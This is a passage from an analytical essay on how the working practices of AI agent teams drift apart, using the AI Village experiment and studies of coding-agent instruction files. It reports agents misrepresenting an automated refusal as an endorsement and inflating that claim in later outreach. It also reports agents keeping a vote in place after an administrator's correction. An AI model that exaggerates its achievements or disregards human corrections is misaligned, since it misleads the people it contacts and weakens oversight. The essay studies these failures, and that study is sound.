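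Chethan proposes letting agents choose only from a shared list of names, which eliminated invented names in a small test. However, Chethan found the three gaps on one platform and tested the remedy on another, so nobody knows how well it would have closed those gaps. A shared list also does not stop a team from changing what it does with a machine whose name everyone agrees on.

### Guides that later agents did not read

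Agents in the AI Village write their own notes. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the Village in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an article in Asterisk magazine. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day, on goals that last one to three weeks. Every agent has a memory file that loads at the start of a session. After 40 actions the agent decides what to add to the file, and when it grows too long, the agent summarises it and works from the summary.

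The agents also write onboarding guides, lists of lessons and histories of the Village for one another, but according to Kozobarich they seldom return to any of them. Nobody points new agents to the guides, and agents rediscover lessons that are already written down. Even with a function for searching the Village's history, they don't routinely use these records.

Agents' local practices probably diverge faster when the agents have not read their shared rules. An agent that has not read the common guide has only its own memory file to go by, and that file depends on what happened to that agent. Kozobarich describes a simulation called TerraLingua that supports this a little, since information stayed more stable there when agents read and reworked one another's records. But she did not compare agents that had read the Village's guides with agents that had not. The Village agents also share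 a chat, where they see one another's habits and, by her account, agree too easily.

Faster divergence does not necessarily mean more danger. If no agent has read a guide, no agent relies on the others to follow it. The worst arrangement is a rule that loads automatically for one team but that another team has to look up. The Delta Points over Iraq were much like this, because the helicopter pilots used these code names and the enroute controller did not know them.

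In the Village, the agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sentence that sounds like a summary of Snook: "Agents independently drift toward locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent." Kozobarich quotes it to explain how a plan for a scavenger hunt grew to include buried time capsules, three data sets and a schedule across 24 time zones. However, the agents did this in five minutes, in one conversation where all of them could see each addition, whereas Snook describes separate units that adapt out of one another's sight.

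The Village's project on global poverty is a better example of how a local practice forms. The agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful, and their record of it in memory became an instruction to include this proof in all future messages. Each later message repeated or enlarged the mistake, and by the end the agents were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

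Corrections from people did not always take effect. During a game, the agents voted out the agent Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An operator who announces a change in practice may therefore need to check the agents' notes afterwards. The task force headquarters had no notes to check after it told the F-15 squadron to obey the Airborne Command Element. Kozobarich selected these episodes from more than a year of daily runs and gives no rate for them, so they show what can happen in a group of agents but not how often.

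### How instruction files change in software projects

Software projects leave much better records. Developers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every change with its date and author. Many repositories now also contain an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of each session. Researchers can therefore read an agent's standing instructions and trace much of how those instructions have changed.

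Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of them. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied files from projects that coding agents had contributed to. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories of the same kind. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, had access to the private repositories of 27 companies.

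| Study | What it counts | Share with more than one recorded change |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | All instructions in each of about 6,000 popular projects | 81.8% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 files for three coding tools | 59% to 67%, depending on the tool |
| Shanto and colleagues | 448 files, with only the changes that agents submitted | 59.6% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Company files that configure AI tools, including commands and descriptions of agents | 26.2% |

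The company figure is much lower than the rest, perhaps because it covers more kinds of file and perhaps because popular public projects attract more people who make edits. A team that never edits a file cannot drift by rewriting it, but its practice can still move away from the file, much as the task force reorganised in 1991 but kept its old plan.

Even the busier files change slowly compared with the fastest case in the earlier calculation, where agents could revise a rule after every run. Zarzycki counted 106,279 changes to these files, about 18 per project. Most of the files are probably less than two years old, so the average would be roughly one change every few weeks. The count excludes notes that an agent keeps for itself outside the repository, which may change much faster.

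People seem to do much of the editing. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical file has a single contributor. Zarzycki found a coding agent's signature on 24.5% of the changes. The true share of agent changes is probably higher, because some tools leave no signature, but a signature does not show which words the agent wrote. The files are therefore better evidence of how standing instructions change than of how agents change their own instructions.

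The changes often follow trouble in the project. Of the edits to the instructions for GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, Shanto and colleagues linked 48.2% to an agent's contribution that had failed or drawn heavy review in the previous two weeks. They could not tell whether the trouble caused the edits. If it did, maintainers learn from failures in their own project, as the F-16 pilots learned from meeting helicopters, but not from failures in other projects.

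Anyone who expects practical drift to show up as missing steps will find mostly the opposite. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 separate instructions in 1,867 repositories. Over a file's life, the number of instructions more than triples, and the longer an instruction has been there, the less likely anyone is to delete it. Chakrabarti thinks this is because maintainers forget why they added a line and then don't dare to remove it. Two findings fit that explanation without proving it. Authors delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and in Zarzycki's sample 74.0% of instructions came without a reason. (Language models did that sorting, and they agreed with one another more than with the human reviewer.)

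An instruction file can grow while practice drifts, just as the written rules over Iraq stayed in place while practice changed. A shortcut would probably appear as an extra line below the old rule, like the online shop's note that one evening log entry is enough. Maintainers do sometimes remove a step. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) gives an example from rsyslog, a program for handling log messages, where the note on one change reads "Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh". It is unclear from the note whether anybody relied on that check, and the project may have moved it somewhere better.

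Occasional clear-outs may be a greater threat to interlocking rules. According to Chakrabarti, 67.2% of deleted instructions disappear when somebody removes at least three-quarters of a file at once. Suppose a maintainer is shortening the shop's file and comes to the line "log every change before making it". If the line gives no reason, the maintainer cannot see that the rollback team depends on it.

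Instruction files also fall behind the code they describe. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives two examples from large projects. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to a new version of a software library, an instruction file named the old version for 13 more days. For 24 days, a file in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports three outdated lines that stayed in their files through 2, 13 and 4 later edits.

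These cases fit Leveson's asynchronous evolution better than practical drift, since one part of the project was changed on purpose without an update to the part that described it. In laboratory tests, Xu and Wu's agents mostly followed the outdated file, while Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents worked around outdated lines but never corrected them. Coding agents therefore look more like the F-15 pilots, who followed a written rule that others had abandoned, than like the helicopter crews. But neither test rewarded agents for finding shortcuts.

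### Instructions that disagree

The closest parallel to two units with clashing rules is a project with a separate instruction file for each coding tool. Dawarich, an application that records where its users have been, has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. AGENTS.md tells agents to check the format of JavaScript code with a program called Prettier, while CLAUDE.md tells them to use one called Biome. If the two programs require different formats, agents that load different files could keep undoing each other's work.

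Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository. They judged that 62 pairs (16.1%) gave different guidance, though none was flatly contradictory. Only 48.2% of the 386 pairs clearly applied to the same part of the project, so some of the differences are probably deliberate. The researchers did not establish when the files had diverged or whether any difference had caused a failure.

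Their test would also miss some of the mismatches that matter most for practical drift, because they counted two sections as compatible if a single agent could follow both without conflict. A single agent could easily follow both of the shop's notes by logging its changes at six in the evening and undoing any unlogged change it found that was not its own. The notes do harm only when one team follows the first and another team follows the second.

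Many projects have removed the problem by having one file point to the other, which leaves a single text to maintain. Of the 2,388 projects in Zarzycki's sample with both files, only 598 keep separate content in each, and most of the others use a pointer.

Other checks are also limited to one project. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists contradictions within a file and tool-generated files that nobody reviewed among common mistakes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used an existing program to compare each project's instruction files with its code. In 23.0% of 356 repositories, the program flagged references to things that no longer existed, but only 32 of the 50 flags they inspected were clearly right.

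None of these studies compares a project's instructions with those of another project that relies on it, though such links are common enough to make the comparison worthwhile. *WideSWE* (2026) examined about 1.7 million proposed code changes in 103 families of related projects and found that 109,233 (6%) referred explicitly to another project in the same family.

None of the studies and accounts described here reports a failure in which two agent teams separately changed their procedures and the changes then clashed. This is only weak evidence that such failures do not happen, because the studies and accounts mainly cover software repositories, one industrial author's platforms and one public experiment, and nobody involved was searching incident reports. News coverage or a company's own records from 2026 may well contain a case.

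Investigators could also miss a case of drift in front of them. After the shop's outage, they would probably report that the rollback team had undone a working repair, just as the Air Force task force blamed two crews in September 1994. To find the drift, somebody would have to read both teams' notes from months earlier and see that one team depended on the other. Drift may also take time to develop, since the operation over Iraq had run for three years before the shootdown. Researchers could learn more by comparing the instruction files of a few hundred pairs of linked projects than by waiting for an accident.
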